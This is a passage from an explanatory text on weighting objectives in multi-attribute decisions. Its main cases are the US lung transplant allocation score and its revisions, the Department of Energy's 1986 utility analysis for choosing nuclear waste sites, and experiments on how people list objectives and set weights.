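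Once the scales and weights are fixed, anyone can work out the trade-off rates. For example, an adult expected to live about 24 days gets 20 points for urgency, the same number that someone who registered before turning 18 gets for age alone.

Doctors who think the score ranks a patient too low can ask a Lung Review Board for more points under any goal except placement efficiency. Nine reviewers have five days to decide, and if they don't, the patient gets the points requested.

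### Two patients and three sets of weights

In May 2026 the OPTN merged the two distance attributes into one, raised their combined weight from 10 to 15 and cut every other weight by about 5.6 per cent. Two invented patients show what a change of this size can do. They have the same blood type, height and antibodies, and both are adults who have never donated an organ, so only three ratings separate them:

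| | Farah | Neil |
|---|---|---|
| Expected days in the next year without a transplant | 146 (rating 0.246) | 292 (rating 0.038) |
| Expected days in the five years after a transplant | 1,370 (rating 0.750) | 1,461 (rating 0.800) |
| Nautical miles from the donor hospital | 600 (rating 0.650) | 50 (rating 0.980) |

With the 2023 weights, Farah scores 25 × 0.246 + 25 × 0.750 + 10 × 0.650, or 31.4 points. The table below compares her with Neil under three sets of weights. Every row uses the 2026 distance scale to isolate the effect of the weights.

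| Weights for urgency, survival and distance | Farah | Neil |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 25 and 10 (as in 2023) | **31.4** | 30.7 |
| 23.6, 23.6 and 15 (since May 2026) | 33.3 | **34.5** |
| 31.5, 15.7 and 15 (urgency counts twice as much as survival) | **29.3** | 28.5 |

Farah would get the first offer under the 2023 weights and Neil under the 2026 weights. If the weight on distance rises and the other weights shrink in proportion, the order switches when distance reaches about 11.8. The weights in the last row restore the two-to-one ratio between urgency and survival used in the old lung allocation score, which puts Farah ahead again. All three sets of weights look reasonable, and a committee could easily adopt any of them without noticing which of two such patients it would put first.

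### Inferring weights from past rankings

The OPTN obtained possible weights in two ways. One was to work out the weights implied by the old system. Stewart and colleagues applied rank-ordered logistic regression to 6,466 lists from 2018 for adult donors, averaging 402 patients each. This method assumes that each list ranks patients by a hidden score, which is a weighted sum of their attributes plus random variation. It then finds the weights that make the observed rankings most likely.

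The results for adult donors were:

- each point of the old lung allocation score added 0.040
- each nautical mile from the donor hospital subtracted 0.007
- having the donor's own blood type, instead of another compatible type, added 2.016
- being under 12 subtracted 1.601

These figures imply that 25 points of medical priority were worth about 143 miles (25 × 0.040 ÷ 0.007). To compare the attributes' overall importance, Stewart and colleagues calculated how much a patient's score would change if each attribute went from its worst value to its best. The change was 30.9 for distance, 3.8 for medical priority, 2.0 for blood type and 1.6 for age, so distance accounts for 81 per cent of the total.

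This percentage depends heavily on the range of distances in the data, which ran to 4,415 miles, though lungs almost never travel that far. If the longest distance were 1,000 miles, the same coefficients would give distance a share of 48 per cent. The food delivery example had the same weakness, since two plans that nobody was going to choose changed the price of a minute. The trade-off rate of 143 miles for 25 points doesn't depend on the range, so it is a better summary.

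The inferred rate per mile is only an average. The old rules ignored distance within a zone but put it ahead of every other factor between zones, and no single rate can reproduce that. Even so, the inferred scores matched the old rankings fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.93.

A more basic limit of inferring weights from past decisions is that even a perfect match would only have shown what the old policy did. A computer produced the lists by following rules, and Stewart and colleagues note that the weights may not be what the policymakers intended. The old lists also could not supply weights for height or antibodies, which had played no part in the ranking.

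### Asking 196 people

The second way was to ask people to compare the attributes. In 2020 the OPTN invited professionals, patients and the public to do this through an analytic hierarchy process, a method that Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. For each pair of attributes, participants say which matters more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). The method then calculates weights whose ratios approximate the answers.

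Suppose someone says that urgency matters 3 times as much as biology, and biology twice as much as distance. If the same person says that urgency matters 6 times as much as distance, the three answers are consistent and the weights are 67, 22 and 11 per cent. If the person instead says 9 times, no weights fit all three answers. One standard way to set the weights in that case is to multiply each attribute's three ratios together, counting its ratio to itself as 1, and take the cube root. This gives 3.00 for urgency, 0.87 for biology and 0.38 for distance, which are about 71, 21 and 9 per cent of the total. Redundant questions, such as the third one here, show how consistent a person's answers are.

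Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, reports on 196 participants, who took eight minutes on average. They compared every pair of six attributes, fifteen pairs in all, such as urgency with survival and past donors with placement efficiency. A further question divided placement efficiency into its two parts. Participants did not have to compare blood type with height or antibodies, because the committee could use clinical data to see how much each reduced a patient's chance of a match.

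People disagreed most visibly when comparing urgency with survival. Some patients and some hospital professionals gave extreme answers in each direction, so the averages favoured one attribute only moderately. Considering these two attributes alone, Alcorn found that hospital professionals gave urgency 56 per cent of the weight and the general public gave it 36 per cent. For many of the other pairs, individuals within a group disagreed widely, but the groups' averages were close.

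There were striking exceptions. Staff of organ procurement organisations, which recover organs from donors, ranked priority for past living donors first, while every other group ranked it last or second to last. Only hospital professionals ranked medical urgency first.

| Attribute (per cent) | Inferred from old rankings | Lung Committee's own answers | All participants, each group counting equally | Adopted for 2023 |
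|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 7 | 27 | 18 | 25 |
| Survival after transplant | 3 | 10 | 19 | 25 |
| Age | 4 | 26 | 22 | 20 |
| Candidate biology | 5 | 10 | 18 | 15 |
| Past living donor | – | 9 | 11 | 5 |
| Distance | 81 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The committee's published figures add up to only 91, so at least one of them is probably a misprint. Even so, the people who ran the system clearly disagreed with the weights inferred from it.

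The committee followed the participants' answers on distance and roughly on age, but gave past donors less weight than the answers implied because they so rarely need lungs. It also used simulations, including some by an MIT team with Dimitris Bertsimas, which suggested that children would gain little from a weight above 20. In a simulation of the chosen weights, deaths on the waiting list fell from 435 to 260. Counting urgency twice as much as survival would have cut them to 231, but Miller and Alcorn report that weighting the two equally did best when deaths after transplant were also counted.

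Participants had compared urgency with survival for one year after a transplant. The committee later changed the attribute to survival over five years, partly because of participants' comments, but still cited their answers as support for equal weights. This is hard to defend because, even if stated weights are unbiased, a weight makes sense only for the attribute and range that people had in mind. One participant had written, "My vote would be different for longer-term outcomes." About 90 per cent of patients survive the first year, so the one-year measure hardly separated them, while the five-year measure does.

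### Combining the weights of people who disagree

Alcorn gives two overall averages, neither of which is neutral. The first counts every participant equally, which favours the views of hospital professionals, who made up 44 per cent of the total. The second counts each of six groups equally, which gives each member of a small group more influence than each member of a large one.

Arrow's theorem assumes that a rule for combining people's rankings into a group ranking must work for any set of rankings and never produce a cycle. When everyone prefers A to B, the group must too, and the group's order of A and B must depend only on how each person orders those two. With three or more options, the only rules that meet these conditions make one person a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

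The theorem doesn't rule out averaging weights, because weights contain more information than rankings. A patient's score under the average weights equals the average of that patient's scores under each participant's weights. Each patient therefore has a single numerical score, so ranking patients by score can't produce a cycle like the one among Anna, Ben and Carla.

Averaging can let one person's strong preference override a majority, though. Suppose two people give distance 55 and urgency 45, and a third gives distance 10 and urgency 90. The averages are 40 for distance and 60 for urgency. A patient with the top rating on urgency and zero on distance then ranks above a patient with the opposite ratings, although two of the three people would rank them the other way round. This is defensible if the third person really cares more, but unfair if that person simply uses more extreme numbers,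 and nobody can tell which is true from the answers alone. Anyone who knows that the organisers will average the answers also has a reason to exaggerate.

The OPTN avoided part of the problem by treating the exercise as advice. The committee proposed the weights and the Board adopted them, so there was a body with the authority to settle disagreements.

### When an extra option changes the order

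The analytic hierarchy process can also score the options themselves, and there it has attracted a well-known criticism. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two scanners and gives reliability and price equal weight. Scanner B is four times as good as A on reliability, and A is three times as good as B on price. The original method divides a total of 1 between the options on each attribute:

- A gets 0.20 for reliability and 0.75 for price, an average of 0.475
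- B gets 0.80 for reliability and 0.25 for price, an average of 0.525

Now a supplier offers scanner C, which is identical to B. The shares on reliability become 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9, and those on price 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. A now averages 0.356 and B and C average 0.322 each, so A moves into first place, although nobody has learned anything new about A or B. Valerie Belton and Tony Gear published a similar example in 1983.

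Saaty and his colleague Luis Vargas replied that such reversals can be legitimate, because an option's value may depend on how many similar options are available. That may be true of paintings, but it is a strange reason to change a ranking of scanners. A later version of the method addresses the objection more directly by dividing each option's value on an attribute by the best option's value on that attribute. B then scores 0.667 and A 0.625, with or without the copy. Adding an option that becomes the new best on some attribute can still reverse the order.

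The lung score avoids this difficulty because the OPTN used the method only to weight attributes, and it rates patients on fixed scales. A patient with 146 expected days gets the same points for urgency regardless of who else is on the list.

### The blood type correction

Patients of any blood type can accept lungs from type O donors, but type O patients can normally accept lungs only from those donors, who make up about half of all donors. The old system usually put patients with the donor's blood type ahead of those with other compatible types, which reserved most type O lungs for type O patients. The new score dropped that rule and gave patients points according to how hard their blood type is to match.

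The first three months of data showed that this was not enough. Swanner (2023), in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, compares them with the three months before the change:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Transplants for type O patients | 308 | 276 |
| Type O patients' share of all transplants | 45.8% | 35.4% |
| Share of type O donor lungs going to type O patients | 86.3% | 67.5% |

Type O patients made up around half of the waiting list in both periods. Their median wait grew, while the median wait for patients with other blood types shrank. Type O patients were no sicker than the others when they joined the list, but they were sicker by the time they received a transplant.

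The simulations had predicted more transplants for type O patients. When analysts looked for the reason, they found that the program had let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type, so some of the predicted transplants were medically impossible.

The weight had also been misleading. Blood type had a nominal weight of 5, but the rating for biology is (100^*p* − 1) ÷ 99, where *p* is the share of donors who don't match. For type O, *p* is about 0.5 and the rating is 9.1 per cent. Type O patients therefore got 0.455 points, the most any blood type could get. Miller and Alcorn had partly justified the weight by noting that blood type counted for about 5 per cent in the old system. But that figure measured the advantage of an identical type over a compatible one, and the new score removed that advantage.

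The committee left the weight at 5 and changed the scale. It stretched the ratings so that the hardest blood type to match gets the full 5 points, and replaced the steep curve with a gentler one. Type B went from 0.2439 points to 2.2382 and type A from 0.0455 to 0.3032, while type AB stayed at zero. Committee leaders had compared eleven scales. They rejected tying the points to current data on urgency, partly because they would have had to keep adjusting the points.

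The monitoring report was dated 13 July 2023. Public comment opened on 24 August and lasted two weeks instead of the usual minimum of 45 days. The new points took effect on 27 September, eleven weeks after the report and less than seven months after the launch. The OPTN could move so fast because it had planned from the start to count transplants by blood type. A harm to some group that nobody had thought to monitor could have lasted much longer.

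### Results since 2023 and the dispute over distance

*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review, reports that early national and multicentre analyses found higher transplant rates and fewer deaths on the waiting list. Before-and-after comparisons can't separate the effect of the score from other developments in transplant medicine, but the direction of the results agrees with the simulations. The simulations also predicted that the median distance between donor and recipient hospitals would rise from 195 to 353 miles. According to Swanner, it rose from 193 miles before the change to 359 in the first months afterwards.

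Longer journeys brought complaints about cost and logistics, and in November 2025 the OPTN's Board voted to give distance more weight. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* says the change should shorten journeys, simplify allocation and improve compliance with the ranking. Organisations have sometimes offered organs to patients out of order, and HRSA does not expect the new weights to end this practice completely.

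The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient group, wrote to HRSA and the OPTN with the support of 17 other organisations. Its letter says that the Lung Committee opposed the change unanimously, that out-of-order offers of lungs had largely stopped by themselves, and that modelling showed more deaths among patients who are hard to match. The OPTN's 2021 simulations lend some support to the last point. Raising the weight of distance from 10 to 15 increased waiting-list deaths from 260 to 269, and a weight of 20 increased them to 280. These simulations are a rough guide at best because they contained the blood type error and used the old distance scales.

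The new distance scale may matter more than the new weight. On the 2023 scale, most of the points lost at short distances were lost between 45 and 90 miles, where teams switch from driving to flying, and points then fell slowly until about 3,000 miles. The 2026 scale drops steeply between 400 and 1,000 miles. A patient 1,000 miles away now gets 11.25 fewer points than one at the donor hospital, whereas under the old weights distance could lower a patient's score by at most 10 points.

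The outcome could affect other organs, because in December 2018 the Board chose this approach, which it calls continuous distribution, as the framework for all of them. Lungs went first, partly because the old system already had formulas for estimating survival with and without a transplant. The plan is for every organ to share the same five goals but have its own attributes and weights.

The new lung weights took effect in May 2026, before the public could formally comment. According to the Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* (2026), comments were open until 3 July, after which the Board was to vote again on whether to make the change permanent.

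## Choosing a nuclear waste site with a utility function

In 1986 the US government had to decide where to look for a permanent underground store for its most radioactive waste. The Department of Energy scored five possible sites with a utility function, using a method from Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. The Hanford site, in Washington State, came last. On 28 May 1986 the government chose three sites for detailed study, including Hanford.

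The U.S. Department of Energy (1986) describes the scoring in *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Sites Nominated for Characterization for the First Radioactive-Waste Repository*. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the department to nominate at least five sites and recommend at least three to the President for "characterization", which meant sinking shafts to the depth of the planned repository and testing the rock. This was expected to cost more than $500 million per site. The government would then build the repository at one of these sites. In draft reports of December 1984, the department had ranked the sites by three simpler methods, which drew so many comments that it started again with a formal analysis.

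### Objectives and scales

Multiattribute utility theory is a way to build a utility function from smaller pieces when outcomes have several attributes. The analyst lists the objectives, gives each one a scale, and checks whether preferences about one attribute depend on the levels of the others. The decision makers then supply a utility curve for each attribute and the trade-off rates between them. Finally, the analyst combines the pieces into one score per option and varies the assumptions to see whether the ranking changes.

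The department treated the years before and after the repository's closure separately. For the period before closure, about 80 years, it used fourteen attributes. Eight count deaths, among workers or the public, from radiation or other causes, at the repository or during transport. Two measure the costs of the repository and of transport in dollars. The remaining four cover effects on scenery, wildlife, historical sites and local communities. These have no natural unit, so specialists wrote a description for each of several numbered levels. At level 0 on the scale for local communities, 2,000 newcomers spread out over a region of 100,000 people. At level 4, the highest, 10,000 newcomers settle in a few communities in an area of 10,000 people, and the project diverts much of the local water.

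The objective after closure was to protect people's health for 100,000 years. Nobody can predict where people will live over that time or what they will eat, so the department used a proxy, the amount of radioactive material that escapes. It measured this in multiples of a limit set by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). On the agency's figures, a repository of the planned size that leaked up to the limit would cause about 700 cancer deaths over 10,000 years. One attribute covered the first 10,000 years and another the following 90,000.

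Panels of technical specialists estimated how each site would perform. Four senior managers in the department's Office of Civilian Radioactive Waste Management supplied the value judgements. Until the analysts combined the two, the managers did not know the formal estimates and the specialists did not know the managers' trade-off rates. This made it harder for either group to steer the result towards a favourite site.

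### What the independence conditions permit

Fourteen attributes with just five levels each have about 6.1 billion possible combinations, so nobody could judge them one by one. Keeney and Raiffa identified conditions under which people need to answer questions about only one or two attributes at a time:

- *Preferential independence*: the trade-off rate between two attributes does not depend on the levels of the others. Someone who would spend 4 million dollars to prevent a death when a repository hardly disturbs the local towns would spend the same when it disturbs them badly. The analyst can then ask about each trade-off once.
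- *Utility independence*: preferences between gambles on one attribute do not depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. A single utility curve for that attribute then serves in all circumstances. The condition can also apply to a group of attributes.
- *Additive independence*: preferences between gambles depend only on the probabilities for each attribute taken separately, and not on which levels occur together.

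If every group of attributes is utility independent of the rest, the utility function has the multiplicative form

1 + *Ku* = [1 + *Kk*₁*u*₁(*x*₁)] × [1 + *Kk*₂*u*₂(*x*₂)] × … × [1 + *Kkₙuₙ*(*xₙ*)].

Here *u*₁(*x*₁) is the utility of the first attribute alone, from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best. The constant *k*₁ is the overall utility of having that attribute at its best and all the others at their worst. *K* is the value that gives the best possible outcome an overall utility of 1.

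Additive independence is a stronger condition and permits a simpler formula:

*u* = *k*₁*u*₁(*x*₁) + *k*₂*u*₂(*x*₂) + … + *kₙuₙ*(*xₙ*).

This is a weighted sum of the separate utilities, with weights that add up to 1. The multiplicative form converges to this sum as *K* approaches 0.

Two gambles show how the additive and multiplicative formulas differ. The first gives an even chance that deaths and cost are both at their best levels or both at their worst. The second gives an even chance of the best level on deaths and the worst on cost, or the reverse. Each attribute has an even chance of its best level in both gambles, so the additive formula must score them equally. A cautious person may well prefer the second, because it rules out the worst level on both attributes at once. The multiplicative formula can represent this preference. If *k* is 0.6 for each attribute, *K* is about −0.56,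 and the second gamble has an expected utility of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the first.

The department reports that its discussions with the managers supported the additive form. It also tested this choice by putting the additive score into an exponential function, with a penalty for sites that did badly on many attributes at once. This amounted to trying the multiplicative form, because an exponential turns a sum into a product. The five sites stayed in the same order, even with a strong penalty.

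### The managers' judgements

To find the utility curve for leaks after closure, the analysts asked the managers for a midpoint. This was the level at which reducing leakage from the worst case to the midpoint was worth as much as reducing it from the midpoint to zero. The managers' answers lay close to a straight line, so the department made utility fall in proportion to leakage.

It used straight lines for deaths and costs too, which implies neutrality towards risk. An even chance of 350 deaths or none therefore counts the same as 175 deaths for certain. The five levels on the scale for local communities were unevenly spaced, at 0, 8, 20, 60 and 100 per cent of the worst harm, so the step from level 2 to level 3 mattered five times as much as the step from level 0 to level 1.

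The managers then set trade-off rates between money and everything else:

| Harm | Extra cost the managers judged equally bad |
|---|---|
| Death of one worker | $1 million |
| Death of one member of the public | $4 million |
| Worst level of harm to local communities, compared with none | $500 million |
| Worst level of harm to scenery, compared with none | $100 million |
| Worst level of harm to wildlife, compared with none | $30 million |
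| Worst level of harm to historical sites, compared with none | $20 million |

To weight the two periods after closure, the managers compared two imaginary sites. Site A leaks almost nothing for 10,000 years, then 100 times the EPA limit over the next 90,000. Site B leaks 10 times the limit in the first period and almost nothing afterwards. Someone could prefer A because the regulations emphasise the first 10,000 years, or B because it leaks a tenth as much in total. Someone could also consider them equal, because they leak at about the same rate per year during their bad periods.

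After considerable discussion, the managers took the third view as their main case. On the department's utility scales, A scores about 100 in the first period and −1,011 in the second, while B scores −900 and about 100. If the two sites are equally good, then

100*k*₁ − 1,011*k*₂ = −900*k*₁ + 100*k*₂.

This makes *k*₁ about 1.11 times *k*₂, so the weights are 0.526 and 0.474. The managers had to say when two outcomes were equally good, but never had to name a weight directly. The next section is about whether people can make such comparisons reliably.

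### How the sites ranked

The trade-off rates let the department convert each site's harms before closure into an equivalent cost. At Richton Dome, for example, the specialists expected 5.3 deaths among the public from accidents during transport. At 4 million dollars each, these add 21.2 million. The utility before closure is

121 − (total equivalent cost in millions of dollars ÷ 200).

The two constants merely fit the results to a scale from 0 to 100, on which one point is worth 200 million dollars.

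| | Yucca Mountain, Nevada | Richton Dome, Mississippi | Deaf Smith County, Texas | Davis Canyon, Utah | Hanford, Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Tuff (volcanic ash) | Salt | Salt | Salt | Basalt |
| Health and safety ($m) | 83 | 64 | 74 | 80 | 120 |
| Environment and local communities ($m) | 71 | 139 | 119 | 220 | 23 |
| Repository and transport costs ($m) | 8,900 | 9,970 | 10,620 | 11,640 | 14,350 |
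| Total equivalent cost ($m) | 9,054 | 10,173 | 10,813 | 11,940 | 14,492 |
| **Utility before closure** | **75.7** | **70.1** | **66.9** | **61.3** | **48.5** |
| **Utility after closure** | **99.98** | **99.99** | **99.98** | **99.99** | **99.76** |

Hanford ranked fifth both before and after closure, so it stayed fifth however the department weighted the two periods. It also stayed fifth when the department made optimistic or pessimistic assumptions about all the sites. It had the least effect on the environment and local communities, but the estimates imply about 72 deaths there before closure, mostly of workers in ordinary accidents, compared with about 40 each at Yucca Mountain and Richton. Those two sites have different health and safety scores because more of the deaths at Yucca Mountain are among the public, and these count four times as much as workers' deaths.

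With the main estimates, the sites ranked in the same order for the two periods combined as for the period before closure, unless utility after closure had a weight above about 0.998. Safety after closure had little effect on the ranking, even though the department's own guidelines gave it "primary significance", because the specialists expected all five sites to leak so little that the best and worst were only 0.23 points apart. By the EPA's conversion, that difference is about 16 deaths in 100,000 years.

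These expectations may have been too optimistic. The department acknowledged that errors of judgement or unforeseen ways of leaking might outweigh the differences between the sites. Under its pessimistic assumptions about leakage, Yucca Mountain ranked first only if the weight on the period after closure was below about 0.2, and it fell out of the top three if the weight was above about 0.35.

### Three sites as a portfolio

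The three highest scores belonged to Yucca Mountain, Richton Dome and Deaf Smith. The government chose Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith and Hanford.

In the foreword to the analysis, the U.S. Department of Energy compares its task to choosing a portfolio. It was picking a set of three sites, and a set can have properties that no single site has, such as a variety of rock types. If two sites are in the same kind of rock, one flaw might rule out both, so the three best individual sites might not make the best set.

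The argument is sound in principle, because the government planned to study three sites but build at only one. A third site is a reserve, so its high construction cost matters only if the government builds there, and its usefulness depends on whether it is likely to pass if the others fail.

The following example uses the department's utilities before closure but invented chances of failure. Suppose that Yucca Mountain, Richton and Deaf Smith each have a 30 per cent chance of proving unsuitable, and Hanford a 50 per cent chance. The government builds at the highest-scoring site that passes, and the outcome has a utility of 0 if none does. The expected utilities are:

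| Sites studied | If salt sites pass or fail together | If all sites pass or fail independently |
|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Richton, Deaf Smith | 67.7 | **71.9** |
| Yucca Mountain, Richton, Hanford | **69.9** | 69.9 |
| Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith, Hanford | 69.2 | 69.2 |

Hanford is the worst site in this example on both score and chance of success. It still belongs in the best set of three if the salt sites share their flaws, because a second salt site then adds nothing. If the sites fail independently, the best set excludes Hanford. The choice therefore depends on how likely the sites are to fail together, which scores for individual sites don't show.

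The department's argument predated its choice. Its guidelines of December 1984 required it to set an initial order of preference and then a final order that took account of diversity in rock types and in "geohydrologic settings", the combinations of geology and groundwater around the sites. The formal analysis covered only the first step. The department considered a full portfolio analysis too complicated to include and left the comparison of different sets of sites to a separate report.

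Diversity can explain only part of the choice, however. Each of the five sites was in a different geohydrologic setting, so any three would have included three settings. But three sites were in salt, one in tuff and one in basalt, so the only way to study three types of rock was to choose Yucca Mountain, Hanford and one of the salt sites. This explains the choice of Hanford, but not the choice of Deaf Smith over Richton, the salt site with the highest score. Richton scored higher than Deaf Smith for the period before closure and very slightly higher for the period after it. The department would have needed another reason to prefer Deaf Smith, such as a belief that it was less likely to share a flaw with the other two sites.

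### The charge that cost decided the ranking

Critics said that the department had set aside its own analysis. It did replace the second-ranked site with the fifth. But two of its three choices were among the top three, and it had said in the analysis that the results would "not form the sole basis" for the decision. The criticism is strongest for the choice of Deaf Smith, which the portfolio argument does not justify.

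Other critics objected to the ranking itself. In *Analysis of the MUA Decision Methodology for HLW Repository Siting*, a conference paper on the U.S. Department of Energy's multiattribute analysis, Weiner and Quiggle argue that construction costs drove the result. The department's figures support this. Costs differed between sites by as much as $5,450 million, while all the other attributes together differed by no more than $158 million. The department itself says that cost dominated the ranking for the period before closure.

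The department also tried values for human life 25 times as high, at 25 million dollars for a worker and 100 million for a member of the public, and the sites stayed in the same order. Richton would overtake Yucca Mountain only at about 60 times the original values, or around 240 million dollars for each death among the public. Hanford could not rank first at any value of life, because it had the highest cost and the worst results for health and safety.

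Leaving out cost changes the ranking before closure to Hanford, Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith, Richton, Davis Canyon. The first three are the three sites the government chose, and they remain the top three when safety after closure is added with a weight below about 0.57. The department's guidelines ranked cost as the least important consideration before closure, so an official might have thought it right to disregard cost when choosing sites to study.

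That is only a conjecture, since the match doesn't show how anyone reasoned. It also requires officials to have ignored cost almost completely while still counting effects on the environment and local communities. On the department's figures for the period before closure, Hanford enters the top three only if a dollar of cost counts for less than about 1.4 cents. If only health and safety count, the three salt sites come first however the two periods are weighted, and they would be the least varied set of rocks possible.

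The department thought its cost estimates for the repository could be 35 per cent too high or too low, because nobody had built one before. If Hanford's cost came in at the bottom of its range and the other sites' costs matched their main estimates, Hanford would narrowly beat Richton. The department considered this very unlikely, since whatever made one repository cheaper would probably make the others cheaper too.

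Weiner and Quiggle also tested how much the ranking depended on the four managers. They kept the department's estimates for the sites but took new value judgements from fifteen environmental studies students, with three students drawing the utility curve for each attribute. Some of them could not name a maximum acceptable cost. The resulting utilities before closure were:

| Site | Department's managers | Students |
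|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain | 75.7 (1st) | 68.0 (3rd) |
| Richton Dome | 70.1 (2nd) | 71.3 (1st) |
| Deaf Smith | 66.9 (3rd) | 70.3 (2nd) |
| Davis Canyon | 61.3 (4th) | 55.8 (5th) |
| Hanford | 48.5 (5th) | 57.7 (4th) |

Weiner and Quiggle conclude that the results depend strongly on who makes the value judgements, and recommend asking a representative group of the public or the people affected. Their figures support this conclusion for the order of the sites, but the students and the managers, who took very different views of cost, put the same three sites at the top, which did not include Hanford. Fifteen students from one college are a small and unrepresentative sample, but their answers make it harder to attribute Hanford's low rank to the managers' values alone.

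The students also used the department's estimates of what would happen at each site, which Weiner and Quiggle call probably the greatest flaw in their study. They would have liked experts from the states, Native American tribes and other agencies to help rate the sites. A utility function separates facts from values in principle, but people who distrust an organisation may dispute its facts as well as its values.

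### The 1987 amendments

The choice of three sites did not last long, because in 1987 Congress amended the Nuclear Waste Policy Act so that the department would study only Yucca Mountain. Weiner and Quiggle write that no methodical analysis guided this decision, and that it apparently rested on a single attribute, political feasibility.

Congress chose the site with the department's highest score, but it gave up the portfolio of three sites. In the invented example above, studying Yucca Mountain alone has an expected utility of 53.0, compared with 69.2 for the three sites chosen in 1986. Dropping the other two saved at least a billion dollars in expected study costs, which is worth 5 points on the same scale. That saving would have justified dropping them only if Yucca Mountain was much more likely to pass than the example assumes, or if the government could easily start again elsewhere.

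## Experiments on whether people can state what they want

The nuclear waste managers judged when two imaginary sites would be equally good, and 196 people compared attributes for the lung score. All of them gave answers, which analysts turned into weights. Experiments since the 1970s suggest that such weights depend heavily on how the analyst lists the attributes and words the questions. People also tend to leave out many things they care about, and no choice of weights can make up for a missing attribute.

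### Objectives that people leave out

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list every objective that mattered to them in a decision of their own. The students then ticked the objectives that applied to them on a master list of about 30, and marked which of these they had already written down in their own words. The other objectives they ticked were ones they recognised as relevant but had left off their own lists.

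| Decision | Participants | Relevant objectives | Left out at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which business school to attend | 62 full-time students | 13.6 | 7.6 |
| Which business school to attend | 70 executives studying at weekends | 14.3 | 7.7 |
| Which summer internship to take | 28 students | 14.8 | 7.9 |

Each group left out more than half of its objectives. The internship students were looking for a placement at the time and had a week to think, with a reminder halfway through.

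Many of the missing objectives were important. The executives ranked their top ten a week after making their lists, and 35 per cent had left out the one they ranked first. On a scale from 1 to 9, the internship students gave an average of 6.8 to the objectives they had left out and 7.4 to those they had listed. They gave only 2.9 to a bogus objective that the researchers had added, so they weren't rating everything highly.

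The ratings can't rule out the possibility that a long list persuades people to care about something they would otherwise have ignored. Bond and colleagues also have no direct evidence that a fuller list leads to better decisions.

They found a similar pattern at Seagate Software, which had grown out of about a dozen acquired firms. In 1995 Keeney began helping the company work out its objectives. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each and sent them written lists to correct. The average executive had supplied 14 of the 39 objectives on the combined list, or 36 per cent. Only seven of the 12 had mentioned making significant profits.

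The executives agreed that the combined list represented what the company wanted. Some may have accepted colleagues' aims that they didn't hold before, so their agreement doesn't prove that each had forgotten 25 objectives. But an optimiser working from one executive's list would have missed most of what the group later endorsed. Boston's four goals for school start times had a similar gap, since none covered how far a start time would move.

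### Prompting for more

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), Bond, Carlson and Keeney tested ways to get fuller lists. In the largest experiment, 295 business students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for choosing an internship. Each then received one of six requests to add more:

| Request | Average number added |
|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 |
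| Add more, after a warning that people usually list less than half | 2.77 |
| The warning, plus a target of at least three | 3.08 |
| The warning, plus four categories to consider | 3.56 |
| The warning, plus a target of at least six | 3.90 |
| The warning, plus a target of at least nine | 4.87 |

The warning accounted for most of the difference. Categories added little beyond it, and the gap between those two groups could have been due to chance. The students rated the added objectives as highly as the original ones, so the higher targets don't seem to have led them to list trivial objectives.

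Sample objectives were less helpful. In another experiment, some students choosing a business school saw four examples, most of them about reputation, before listing their own objectives. They later recognised on average 10.8 objectives they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students given no help. The examples may have kept the first group's attention on reputation.

Bond and colleagues therefore recommend that people write their own list first, try to double it, and only then look at anyone else's. In a group, each member should do this before any discussion. The same order seems sensible when a language model helps a manager state an objective, since the model's suggestions might narrow the manager's list if they came first.

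### Splitting an attribute into parts

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, found that people also gave an objective significantly more weight when a list described it in more detail. They asked people to weight three objectives, described using three, four, five or six attributes. The effect appeared with several ways of measuring the weights, but it was smaller when the researchers inferred them from people's judgements of whole options.

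Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, suggest that people start by giving every item an equal weight and then adjust too little. Suppose a director would, on full reflection, give cost 50 per cent, service 30 and the environment 20, but moves only halfway from equal weights to these figures. The last column shows what happens if the list replaces "environment" with noise, air quality and landscape:

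| | On full reflection | Three items on the list | Environment split into three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 50 | 41.7 | 35 |
| Service | 30 | 31.7 | 25 |
| Environment in total | 20 | 26.7 | 40 |

The environment goes from last place to first, although the director's values haven't changed. Jacobi and Hobbs use a model of this kind to estimate the bias and correct for it.

Other researchers doubt that individuals behave so regularly. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, warn that averages over large groups tend towards even weights and do not describe individuals. In an experiment in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, splitting an attribute could lower its weight as well as raise it. The paper's explanation is that the numbers people give mainly reflect how they rank the attributes, and only partly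 how much more important one is than another.

A bias in the average answer is still a problem for an organisation that relies on that average, whether or not any individual member shares the bias. The organisers of the lung exercise asked about placement efficiency as a single item and divided its weight afterwards. If they had listed travel costs and the other drawbacks of distance separately, distance might well have been given more than the 10 per cent it received.

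### Weights that ignore the range

As in the lung exercise, a weight applies only to the range people had in mind when they gave it, so price should count for little when every option costs nearly the same. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) varied the range in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* and found that people adjusted their weights too little under both methods tested.

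They measured this with an index that is 0 if people make no adjustment and 1 if they adjust fully. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reports that their results ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. A 2005 experiment by Gedenk and Sattler had the same mean. In 1991, Beattie and Baron found no response to the range in five of their six experiments.

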